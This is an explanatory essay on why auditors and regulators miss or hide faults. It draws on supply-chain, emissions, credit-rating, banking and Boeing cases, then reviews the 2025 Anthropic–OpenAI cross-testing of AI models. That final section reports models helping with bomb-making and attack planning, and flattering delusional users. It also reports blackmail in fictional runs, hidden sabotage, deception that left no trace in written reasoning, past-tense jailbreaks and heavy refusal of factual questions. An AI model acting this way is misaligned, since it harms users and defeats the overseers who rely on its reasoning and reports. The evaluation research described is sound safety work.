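If an auditor's interest in pleasing the client explains the false reports in Gujarat, who pays should also matter in other kinds of audit. Clothing, toy and electronics brands often have auditors check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Some of these audits fail badly. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped behind locked exits. Auditors had certified the factory only weeks earlier against a respected standard that forbids locked exits.

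*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compares audits of the same factory under different conditions. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid, about 5.9 violations compared with 6.5.

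The effect is in the expected direction but much smaller than the change in Gujarat. The two are not directly comparable, since one study counts labour violations and the other compares pollution readings with an independent measurement. Who chooses the auditor may also matter more than who pays. In the supply-chain data, the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that pays for an audit but can't easily switch to a more lenient auditor has a low q, so the auditor has less to lose by reporting honestly.

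Auditors reported 4% fewer violations when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues allowed for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next, so repairs probably don't fully explain the difference. Returning auditors may be friendlier with the managers and leave out violations they find, or they may recheck the problems they noticed last time and miss new ones. Rotating auditors could help with both, though a new auditor has to learn how the organisation works.

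Better-trained teams also reported more violations. Each extra course that a team's best-trained member had taken was associated with 0.14 more reported violations. These courses covered practical skills such as recognising manipulated payrolls. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Teams with more experienced members reported more violations, but the gain from each extra year got smaller. All-female teams reported about 5% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more. Short and colleagues think this may reflect differences in how men and women search for problems and how willing workers are to speak to them. These results suggest that an honest auditor can still miss a good deal, and that better incentives alone will not fix this.

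Nobody re-inspected these factories to check the audits, so Short and colleagues could not tell how many violations existed. They treated higher counts as a sign of better audits, which is reasonable when comparing audits of the same factory, but an overzealous auditor would also have raised the count. The auditing company assigned its staff mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that the best auditors went to the worst factories.

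### When auditors compete for customers

Competition can make auditing worse, though it usually improves a service, because the paying customer may want a lenient result. Car owners in New York State must have their vehicle's emissions tested and can choose among thousands of private garages. The state fixes the price of the test, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere during the period studied, so garages cannot attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail.

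Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. After they adjusted for the car's age, model and mileage and for the area, each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, a garage with one extra competitor passed roughly one in every hundred cars that it would otherwise have failed.

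Bennett and colleagues did not retest the cars, so they inferred cheating from the pattern of results, which is fairly convincing. Some garages, such as those of police departments and utilities, tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with local competition. Competition also had little effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. It had a larger effect on older models, whose tests were easier to manipulate. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition more leniently than established ones.

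The study also gives a real example of q. Failing the test made an owner 11% less likely to return to the garage the following year. The garage stood to lose much more than the test fee, because most garages also repair cars. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, about half of which would be gross profit. On average, 42% of owners returned the next year. If the 11% is a reduction relative to that rate, it amounts to about 4.6 percentage points, and a garage that did all the work on such a car would lose about $50 in expected profit by failing it:

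0.046 × $1,100 ≈ $51

This rough calculation shows that a small q can matter if V is large. The expected penalty was not obviously high enough to offset that effect. In 2010 the state audited garages nearly 7,000 times, then revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

Encouraging more companies to audit AI developers could therefore make reports less honest if developers can freely choose their auditors. Having few auditors doesn't solve the problem by itself. A large auditor has a valuable reputation to protect, but so did Arthur Andersen. A reputation for accuracy can help if someone other than the client cares about it. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that more accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge higher prices even under the old system.

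### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They originally charged the investors who used the ratings. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For those four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors, and the gap disappeared once S&P charged issuers instead. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, either because they were likely to bring in higher fees or because they had lower credit quality. This is what the model predicts, since larger fees raise V and a weak borrower has more reason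 to look for a more lenient agency.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), however, found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults after issuers began to pay them. It interprets their higher ratings as better informed. An issuer that pays for a rating may give the agency more information, even though the payment creates a conflict of interest. The bond evidence therefore shows fairly clearly that who pays can change the rating, but not that the change made ratings less accurate.

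Changing who pays the auditor is an improvement only if the new payer wants accurate reports, and investors have interests of their own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which ratings paid for by investors seemed biased by the positions those clients held. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who presumably could more easily spot a dubious rating. A fund that pays for AI audits could similarly want a particular answer, whether it is run by companies that use AI or by people who think AI is dangerous.

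### Bias without intent

In the model, an auditor knows the truth and decides whether to report it. Several psychologists and management scholars think this assumption is often wrong. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, describe "moral seduction", in which conflicts of interest gradually compromise professionals who are often unaware of how far this has gone. An auditor who would like the client's accounts to be right may accept a convenient explanation quickly and examine an inconvenient one closely. Many small judgements of this kind can produce a false report without anyone deciding to lie.

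In experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that people's judgements shifted towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements were consistent with their public ones, which suggests they believed what they said and were not just trying to please someone.

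If an auditor does not know it is biasing a report, it will not weigh the loss of a client against the risk of a penalty. Raising L may then do little except frighten auditors who already think they are honest. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997), in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, argued that American auditors could not be impartial under the arrangements they worked under. Nelson, responding to later work, argued that reformers should trust the profession and gather more data before acting. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, answered that doing nothing was riskier than reform.

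"Impossible" seems too strong, because the same firms in Gujarat became much more truthful when their incentives changed. But that experiment is not a good test of unconscious bias, because many auditors there seem to have deliberately invented their readings. Measuring a chemical in wastewater also leaves less room for wishful thinking than judging whether a company's estimate is reasonable. Much of the work in an AI safety audit requires that kind of judgment. An evaluator may have to decide whether a model's strange behaviour is a warning sign or a quirk, and whether a safeguard is good enough.

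Removing the auditor's stake in the client's success, as random assignment does, should help with both deliberate and unconscious bias. Back-checks may also help with unconscious bias if auditors see the results, since an auditor who thinks its readings are fair can learn that they are consistently too low. Penalties can help indirectly by giving an audit firm a reason to have a second team review its judgements. The experiments do not show how large unconscious bias is in a working audit firm, so it is hard to say how much of the problem would remain once an auditor had nothing to gain by lying.

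### What the remedies cost, and what they need

None of these remedies gives an auditor access to an organisation that refuses to take part. They mostly improve detection and disclosure, and the last one in the table deals with consequences.

| Remedy | Condition it acts on | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside body assigns auditors at random | Disclosure | Strong as part of the Gujarat package; unknown alone | Auditors have to learn about unfamiliar clients |
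| A central pool pays a fixed fee that covers the work | Detection and disclosure | Strong as part of the package; modest support from supply chains and disputed support from bond ratings | A levy or public money; the fee in Gujarat was nearly twice the old price |
| Back-checks | Disclosure, and detection if auditors learn from them | Strong as part of the package; tentative alone | A second measurement at a sample of sites |
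| Pay for accuracy | Detection and disclosure | Suggestive, from the timing of the change in Gujarat | Little extra pay on average, but it requires back-checks |
| Rotation of individual auditors | Detection and disclosure | Moderate: repeat auditors reported 4% fewer violations | Loss of knowledge about the client |
| Practical training | Detection | Moderate: better-trained teams reported more violations | Courses and staff time |
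| Limits on shopping among auditors | Disclosure | Moderate, from a very large study of emissions tests | Less choice, and possibly higher prices or slower service |
| Penalties that follow from audit findings | Correction | Moderate: the factories facing the harshest penalties cleaned up most | Enforcement staff and the cost of repairs |

Back-checks and pay for accuracy work only if someone can measure the same fact again. A second inspector can take another sample of a factory's wastewater, but nobody can directly measure the chance that an AI system will cause a disaster next year. If two auditors disagree about that chance and no disaster happens, both could still have been reasonable. A regulator that paid auditors for agreeing with a second auditor would mainly reward them for guessing what that auditor would say.

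Parts of an AI audit are easier to repeat. A second evaluator could rerun a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, or check whether a developer had restricted access to a model as the first auditor reported. The developer would have to preserve the same version of the model and the relevant records, and the evaluators would have to allow for the model giving different answers to the same question. Even then, a back-check would catch only an auditor who had misreported the result. The colleges in Gujarat used the same methods as the auditors, so both would have missed any pollutant those methods couldn't detect. Two AI evaluators running the same inadequate test would likewise reach the same wrong result.

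A supervisor could instead test auditors by planting a fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which a supervisor secretly changes something at random and checks whether the person monitoring it reports the change. For AI, the supervisor could hide a flaw in a model before giving it to an auditor, or insert a false entry into a set of safety records. This would show whether the auditor can find a known kind of fault and is willing to report it, but not whether the auditor would notice a danger that nobody has thought of.

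## Does inspection from above work better?

Usually only a government can impose random assignment or back-checks on a whole industry, and it can also do the inspecting itself. In field experiments, government audits reduced theft from Indonesian road projects, and workplace inspections probably prevented some injuries in the United States. But American regulators with far more power than any peer reviewer failed to correct serious faults at banks and Boeing.

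### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

In the early 2000s the Indonesian government used a World Bank loan to pay for small building projects in about 15,000 villages a year. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's ordinary annual budget. Villagers elected a team to buy materials and hire workers, and the team had to account for the money at three open meetings. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested two ways of preventing theft in 608 Javanese villages that were about to surface a dirt road.

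One was a government audit. A road normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the national development audit agency. Olken told 283 villages, in randomly chosen subdistricts, that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

The other was wider participation. Javanese villagers think it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. The researchers therefore sent 300 or 500 invitations per meeting in 401 villages. In about half of these villages, they included an anonymous comment form with each invitation, and a research staff member read out a summary of the replies. They assigned the audits and the invitations independently, so some villages got both and some got neither.

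To find out how much money had disappeared, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent:

missing share ≈ ln(reported spending) − ln(estimated spending)

If a village reports $8,000 and the engineers estimate $6,400, the missing share is ln(1.25), or about 22%. Some sand always blows away during construction, so the researchers estimated normal losses by building four short test roads from which they knew nobody had stolen anything. The villagers did not know about the engineers' survey until it happened.

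About 27.7% of spending was missing in villages without a guaranteed audit, compared with 19.2% in villages with one. The estimated reduction ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical method, and not every estimate is statistically significant. Encouraging participation raised attendance at the meetings by about 40%, but it reduced missing spending by only 2 or 3 percentage points on average, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

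Participation had some success that the averages don't show. Invitations sharply reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, which were most of the cost. A cheated worker could recover his own pay by complaining, but would get only a small share of the benefit from better gravel. Comment forms reduced missing spending when schools distributed them, but not when neighbourhood heads did. The heads seem to have given the forms to villagers who were friendly to the project.

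The experiment compares inspection from above with public participation. Because villagers are not professional peers, it cannot show how a team of road builders from another village would have done as inspectors. But peer auditors, like the villagers, can have little to gain from finding a fault, and the organisation they check may also be able to choose friendly ones.

The audits still left a fifth of the money missing because most of the problems they found could not support a prosecution. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly missing receipts or skipped bidding procedures. Village heads had more to fear from voters. Olken estimated that an audit reduced missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years. The audits also seem to have worked mainly as a threat, since villages audited only after construction did about as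 well as those audited during it.

Some officials may have switched to a form of corruption that the auditors did not examine. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages, although officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do better work. Even so, the audits appear to have been worth the money, since each cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468.

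Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a working paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and reached a more favourable conclusion about monitoring by villagers. They separated villages by whether an audit was coming. The table gives the average share of spending that was missing. "Participation" means that schools handed out the invitations or forms.

| | No guaranteed audit | Guaranteed audit |
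|---|---|---|
| No extra participation | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Extra participation | 21.2% | 20.1% |

On these figures, participation alone did almost as well as an audit alone, and combining them brought no further improvement. Gonzalez and colleagues also found that villagers attended and spoke less at meetings when an audit was coming, perhaps because they expected the auditors to deal with any theft. Results for subgroups are less reliable than the main comparison, especially when researchers choose the subgroups after the experiment. But the result is a reason to doubt that a government would get the full benefit of peer audit by adding it to inspections.

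### Random inspections of workplaces

California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected businesses had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The study found no loss of jobs or sales.

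The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also used a lottery to choose some workplaces with high injury rates for inspection. The same three researchers studied 13,251 of them. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the work, reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3%, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. This probably understates the effect of an actual inspection, because OSHA never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and within three years inspected 24% of those it had not chosen. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. An inspection cost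 OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per injury prevented.

Other evaluations are less encouraging. The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) found no statistically significant effect on injuries or compliance, though it could not rule out a benefit. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate at which OSHA targeted them. Inspection led to a drop of about 20% the following year in the rate of injuries that kept people from their normal work, but had no detectable effect after that. When Li and Singleton used only the 2007 data, as the Labor Department's evaluation had for a similar comparison, they also found little effect, so the department's result may partly reflect its smaller sample.

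Employers themselves report injuries to OSHA, so after an inspection they might hide injuries instead of preventing them. Li and Singleton think this is unlikely, because inspectors who returned within a year very rarely found record-keeping violations. Hidden injuries alone also don't easily explain the fall in compensation costs in California.

The trials suggest that inspection prevents some injuries, perhaps around a tenth, and that the effect may fade. But they compare inspection with no inspection, and a visit from a knowledgeable peer might have prevented some of the same injuries without the threat of a fine.

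### The same bank under two supervisors

Banks chartered by American states allow an unusually clean comparison between state and federal supervisors, who take turns examining them, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and use the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). The law fixes the rotation, so a supervisor cannot look harsh merely because it gets the worst banks.

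*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used these alternating examinations to see whether state and federal supervisors judged the same bank differently. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* describes the sample as state banks with less than $10 billion in assets, from 1996 to 2010. The paper found that federal supervisors downgraded a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and that the states reversed some of these downgrades when their turn came. The same banks reported worse loan quality under federal supervisors, which suggests that a tougher examiner made them more candid.

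Banks with more lenient state supervisors were more likely to get into severe trouble later, so at least some of the leniency was a mistake, not a result of the supervisors knowing local banks better. The reasons for it are less clear. In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues attributed part of it to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In the 2013 version, they instead emphasised the states' concern for the local economy and their smaller resources. They found no support for the idea that supervisors went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

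Competition between regulators can make them more lenient. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that the bank's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there in five years but had not forced the bank to fix them. The bank's fees supplied about 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue, and a bank could switch regulators by changing its charter, so the agency had much the same reason for leniency as an auditor who fears losing a client. The agency also obstructed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's attempts to examine the bank more closely. Congress voted to abolish the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2010.

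### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control system called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground an airliner or refuse to certify it, had approved the design in 2017.

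The FAA lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf. The manufacturer pays them, but they have to represent the FAA's interests. In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by late 2016. About 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing programme of roughly 1,500 people.

A House of Representatives committee found that important information had not left Boeing. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he considered the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing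 also made MCAS more powerful during development. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots needed.

Better access would not have solved everything, because the FAA responded weakly even to a grave danger it had detected. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Instead of grounding the plane, which it had the power to do, the agency warned pilots, told them how to respond, and waited for Boeing to change the software. It grounded the plane only after the second crash, by which time China, the European Union and others had already done so.

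Delegation is hard to avoid because no regulator could employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner. A 2020 law gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act for it and prohibited the company from interfering with them. The FAA had taken back the final safety sign-off on each new MAX in 2019, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of these sign-offs, with the two alternating weeks. As with the state banks, alternation makes it possible to compare the two sides' decisions. An AI regulator that relied on developers' staff to run its tests could alternate with them in the same way.

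### Examiners who worked inside the bank

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners permanently at the largest banks it supervised. After the 2008 financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why the examiners had not seen more of the trouble coming. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) recounts that Beim worked with eight senior New York Fed staff members. They felt they could be blunt because the report was supposed to stay confidential.

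Beim had already advised the New York Fed in 1997, when he recommended that examiners spend more time learning how banks made their money and monitor them continuously, not only in one examination a year. His 2009 report described the risks of such closeness. Examiners deferred to the banks and followed up problems too gently. They also feared contradicting their superiors, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. One employee said he had seen capture set in within three weeks of arriving.

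Recordings by Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, give some idea of how this happened. In one, which ProPublica and *This American Life* published in 2014, a colleague worried after a meeting that tough questions might discourage Goldman from volunteering information in future. The Federal Reserve had the legal right to demand that information. The Dutch board members, who had much weaker powers, gave the same reason for staying on friendly terms with managers. The New York Fed dismissed Segarra after seven months. She said it was because she refused to soften a finding about Goldman, but the New York Fed denied that this was the reason.

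Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators with bank examiners, so this history matters for AI. But the case against close supervision is far from complete. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared similar banks that received different amounts of supervisory attention because of their size rank within a Federal Reserve district. Banks that got more attention held safer loans without growing more slowly or earning less. This suggests that supervision can do some good even when supervisors are too deferential.

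### Shared failures and attempted remedies

Most of these failures have close equivalents in peer oversight.

| Failure | Government oversight | Peer oversight |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation controls what the overseer learns | Boeing employees did not pass on the simulator result | Dutch agencies supplied their boards' documents |
| The organisation can choose a gentler overseer | Banks could change regulators | Accounting firms could change reviewers |
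| The overseer has too little time or staff | The FAA had about 45 people to oversee Boeing's programme | Dutch board members gave 50 to 100 hours a year |
| The overseer finds faults but does not force repairs | Washington Mutual had more than 500 serious deficiencies | The Peach Bottom nuclear plant stayed open after INPO's warnings |

Career ties can also affect both kinds of oversight, because an expert overseer is often a good recruit for the organisation they check. The evidence from banking is weak, but *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found clearer signs among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Cooling-off periods reduce the temptation, though they may also make the regulator a less attractive employer.

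Thin staffing does measurable harm. In 1983 a supervisor of American savings institutions moved an office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its staff did not follow. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), found that institutions in the affected area then took more risks and were more likely to fail. The move had nothing to do with how risky those institutions were, so this is fairly strong evidence that supervision had been restraining them.

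Rotation is a common remedy for overfamiliarity. Olken suggested it for his auditors, since villages might learn how to bribe an auditor they dealt with for years. In a laboratory experiment, *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), Klaus Abbink found that people offered smaller bribes when they faced a different official each round. The experiment did not capture rotation's main drawback, the loss of knowledge about the organisation. When two authorities alternate and one is consistently more lenient, as with the state bank supervisors, it may also undo part of what the stricter one has done.

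Regulators have also tried having a separate team review the judgement of the inspectors who work most closely with an organisation. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve set up a committee that drew on staff from several of its regional Reserve Banks and compared the largest banks with one another. This should make it harder for one resident team to excuse a bank's habits, but the committee's effect is hard to separate from that of the stricter banking rules introduced at the same time.

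A second review is also of little use if nobody acts on the findings of the first. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had been too slow to make the bank fix them.

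## What did AI developers find when they tested each other?

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's AI models for dangerous and dishonest behaviour, and they published the results on 27 August. Each company found faults in the other's models, but unlike a bank supervisor, neither could make the other fix them. A plan for a second round seems to have fallen through. Both companies have since released newer models, so the scores are out of date, but the arrangement is still useful evidence of how rival developers behave as auditors.

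### How the exchange worked

Each company ran its in-house tests on the other's models through an API, a service that lets outside programmers send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models, because the filters would have blocked many of the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves rather than what an ordinary user of ChatGPT or Claude would have seen.

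| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Behaviour tested | Helping with crimes, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, hidden sabotage | Obeying the right instructions when they conflict, resisting manipulation, inventing facts, scheming |
| Clearest fault | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests | The models refused up to 70% of factual questions |
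| Clearest strength | o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most tests | Both models got a perfect score on protecting a secret password |
| Main handicap | Software built for Claude, and no access to the models' private reasoning | Many tests built to catch OpenAI's own models |

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic automated most of its testing. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe how one version of Claude played the users and invented the situations, while another scored the conversations. The scores for helping with misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

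GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave simulated users detailed help with buying nuclear materials, making bombs and planning attacks on sporting events. Anthropic had given the models standing instructions that encouraged cooperation, but with those in place a simple request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, though it took more persuading. All the models except o3 also had problems with sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In the worst cases they encouraged users who seemed to be having delusions, which was especially common with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.

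The results depended on the test. In a separate experiment, Claude ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model without a list of scenarios, and o3 no longer did better than the Claude models. In fictional scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had modified the scenarios for these two models, so it could not compare these rates with those of the other models.

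### What OpenAI found

OpenAI (2025) tested how well the Claude models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. It took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in roughly 20 ways, for example by translating it. An automated grader rated how harmful each answer was, from which OpenAI calculated a score for the most harmful tenth:

score = average of (1 − badness) over the worst 10% of attempts

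A score like this magnifies the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model gives 1,200 perfectly safe answers, but the grader wrongly grades 24 of them (an invented figure) as completely harmful. All 24 land among the worst 120, so the score falls from 1 to 96 ÷ 120 = 0.8, even though the grader misjudged only 2% of the answers.

The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which had often marked Claude's politer refusals as failures. If OpenAI had only wanted to embarrass its rival, it could have published just the raw scores. OpenAI did find one real weakness. Claude sometimes answered a harmful question if the user rephrased it as a question about the past.

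The refusals are harder to judge. When the Claude models were unsure of a fact, they usually declined to answer, which prevented fabrication but made them less useful. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. OpenAI had also switched off web search, and the models do very well on these questions with it. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba thought the right balance lay between the two companies' models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*.

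OpenAI tested for scheming with 13 scenarios that it had designed with Apollo Research, running each 100 times. In one, a model could get a powerful tool only by promising not to use it, and then had a strong reason to break the promise. On average, the two companies' models differed very little. When o3 planned to lie, its written reasoning was usually explicit about the plan, but Opus 4 often deceived without mentioning deception in its reasoning. A developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch deception could therefore miss some of it.

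### Judging the exchange by the four conditions

The companies had narrow access to each other's systems. Anthropic could have run many of its tests as an ordinary customer, and it had already published results for OpenAI's models in its blackmail scenarios. The agreement added relaxed filters and a chance to compare results before publication. The companies tested only publicly available models, and neither reported examining the other's training data, security or internal safety documents. By contrast, the four outside evaluators that OpenAI named in November 2026, none of them a rival developer, can see source code and some unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

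The tests were better at detecting problems, though it is unclear how much either company learned about its own models. OpenAI said Anthropic's results for OpenAI's reasoning models matched its internal findings, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally fitted its existing research priorities. It had already reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak. But it credited Anthropic with testing unusual behaviour, such as whistleblowing, that its own tests did not prioritise. Bowman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's results had taught them about limitations in Claude, but did not say which were new to them.

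Disclosure was the strongest part of the exercise. Both companies published unflattering results about each other, and Anthropic published some about itself. It reported, for instance, that its models succeeded at hidden sabotage more often than OpenAI's, though it thought most of the difference arose because its software handled OpenAI's models badly. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. Neither disclosed whether it could have stopped the other from publishing, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies were free to report something worse.

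Publishing the results also posed fairly little risk to either company's reputation, because each could present the criticism as a problem with an older model. The results came out about seven weeks after the testing ended. By then, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1.

There is little evidence that the exercise led to any corrections. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, invented fewer facts and resisted misuse better. But GPT-5 launched about a month after the tests, which left little time for them to influence it, and OpenAI attributed part of the improvement to a new training technique. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Opus 4.1. Neither company attributed a specific change to a finding by the other. They may have made changes in response to each other's findings, but a developer already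 working on these problems would have reported much the same improvements without the exchange.

### Attempts to repeat it

Both companies spoke warmly about doing this again and wanted other developers to join. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, hoped it would become a regular practice. But Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because it took so much organising. They thought publishing tests for anyone to use would be easier to scale up.

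In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a second agreement. The agreement would have been legally binding, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*. Each company would again have tested the other's commercial models through the API, and neither would have kept the data.

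Accounts of what happened next conflict. Mint described the talks as continuing, as did Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relayed a podcast's account that the companies had reached the contract stage before abandoning the deal for unknown reasons. The second version better fits The Information's headline and its summary, which placed the idea in the "recent past". Either way, the two companies do not appear to have published a second set of results.

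Elon Musk proposed a much larger exchange that month, in which xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies would run their safety tests on one another's models. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reported that he admitted this might not be a perfect solution and said xAI's competitors had not accepted it. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Anthropic had found two sets of tests demanding, and eight companies each testing the other seven would have to arrange 56.

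AI developers still cooperate in other ways. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). That work could include testing, but it is a much vaguer commitment than letting a competitor publish your faults. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also share information, though *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that very few details of how they do so are public.

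A developer can also test a rival's public models without any agreement. Participants in an Anthropic research programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently. Without an agreement, however, the rival does not relax its filters for the tester and has no obligation to respond to the findings.

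### Why a rival might be a good auditor

A rival developer has already built tools for testing models. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run, although it thought common software would make them easier. A rival's staff also have different ideas about where to look for problems. Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team can explore every useful way to design such a test, and the 2025 exercise supports them, since the two companies concentrated on largely different behaviour.

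A competitor also has a reason to report what it finds. Musk compared the current system to grading your own homework, and argued that competitors would at least raise the alarm if they saw a problem (Swissinfo's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente*). Evidence from accounting gives this some support, because reviewers were harsher on firms they competed with. Anthropic reported that a competitor's model, GPT-4.1, had explained how to turn anthrax into a weapon.

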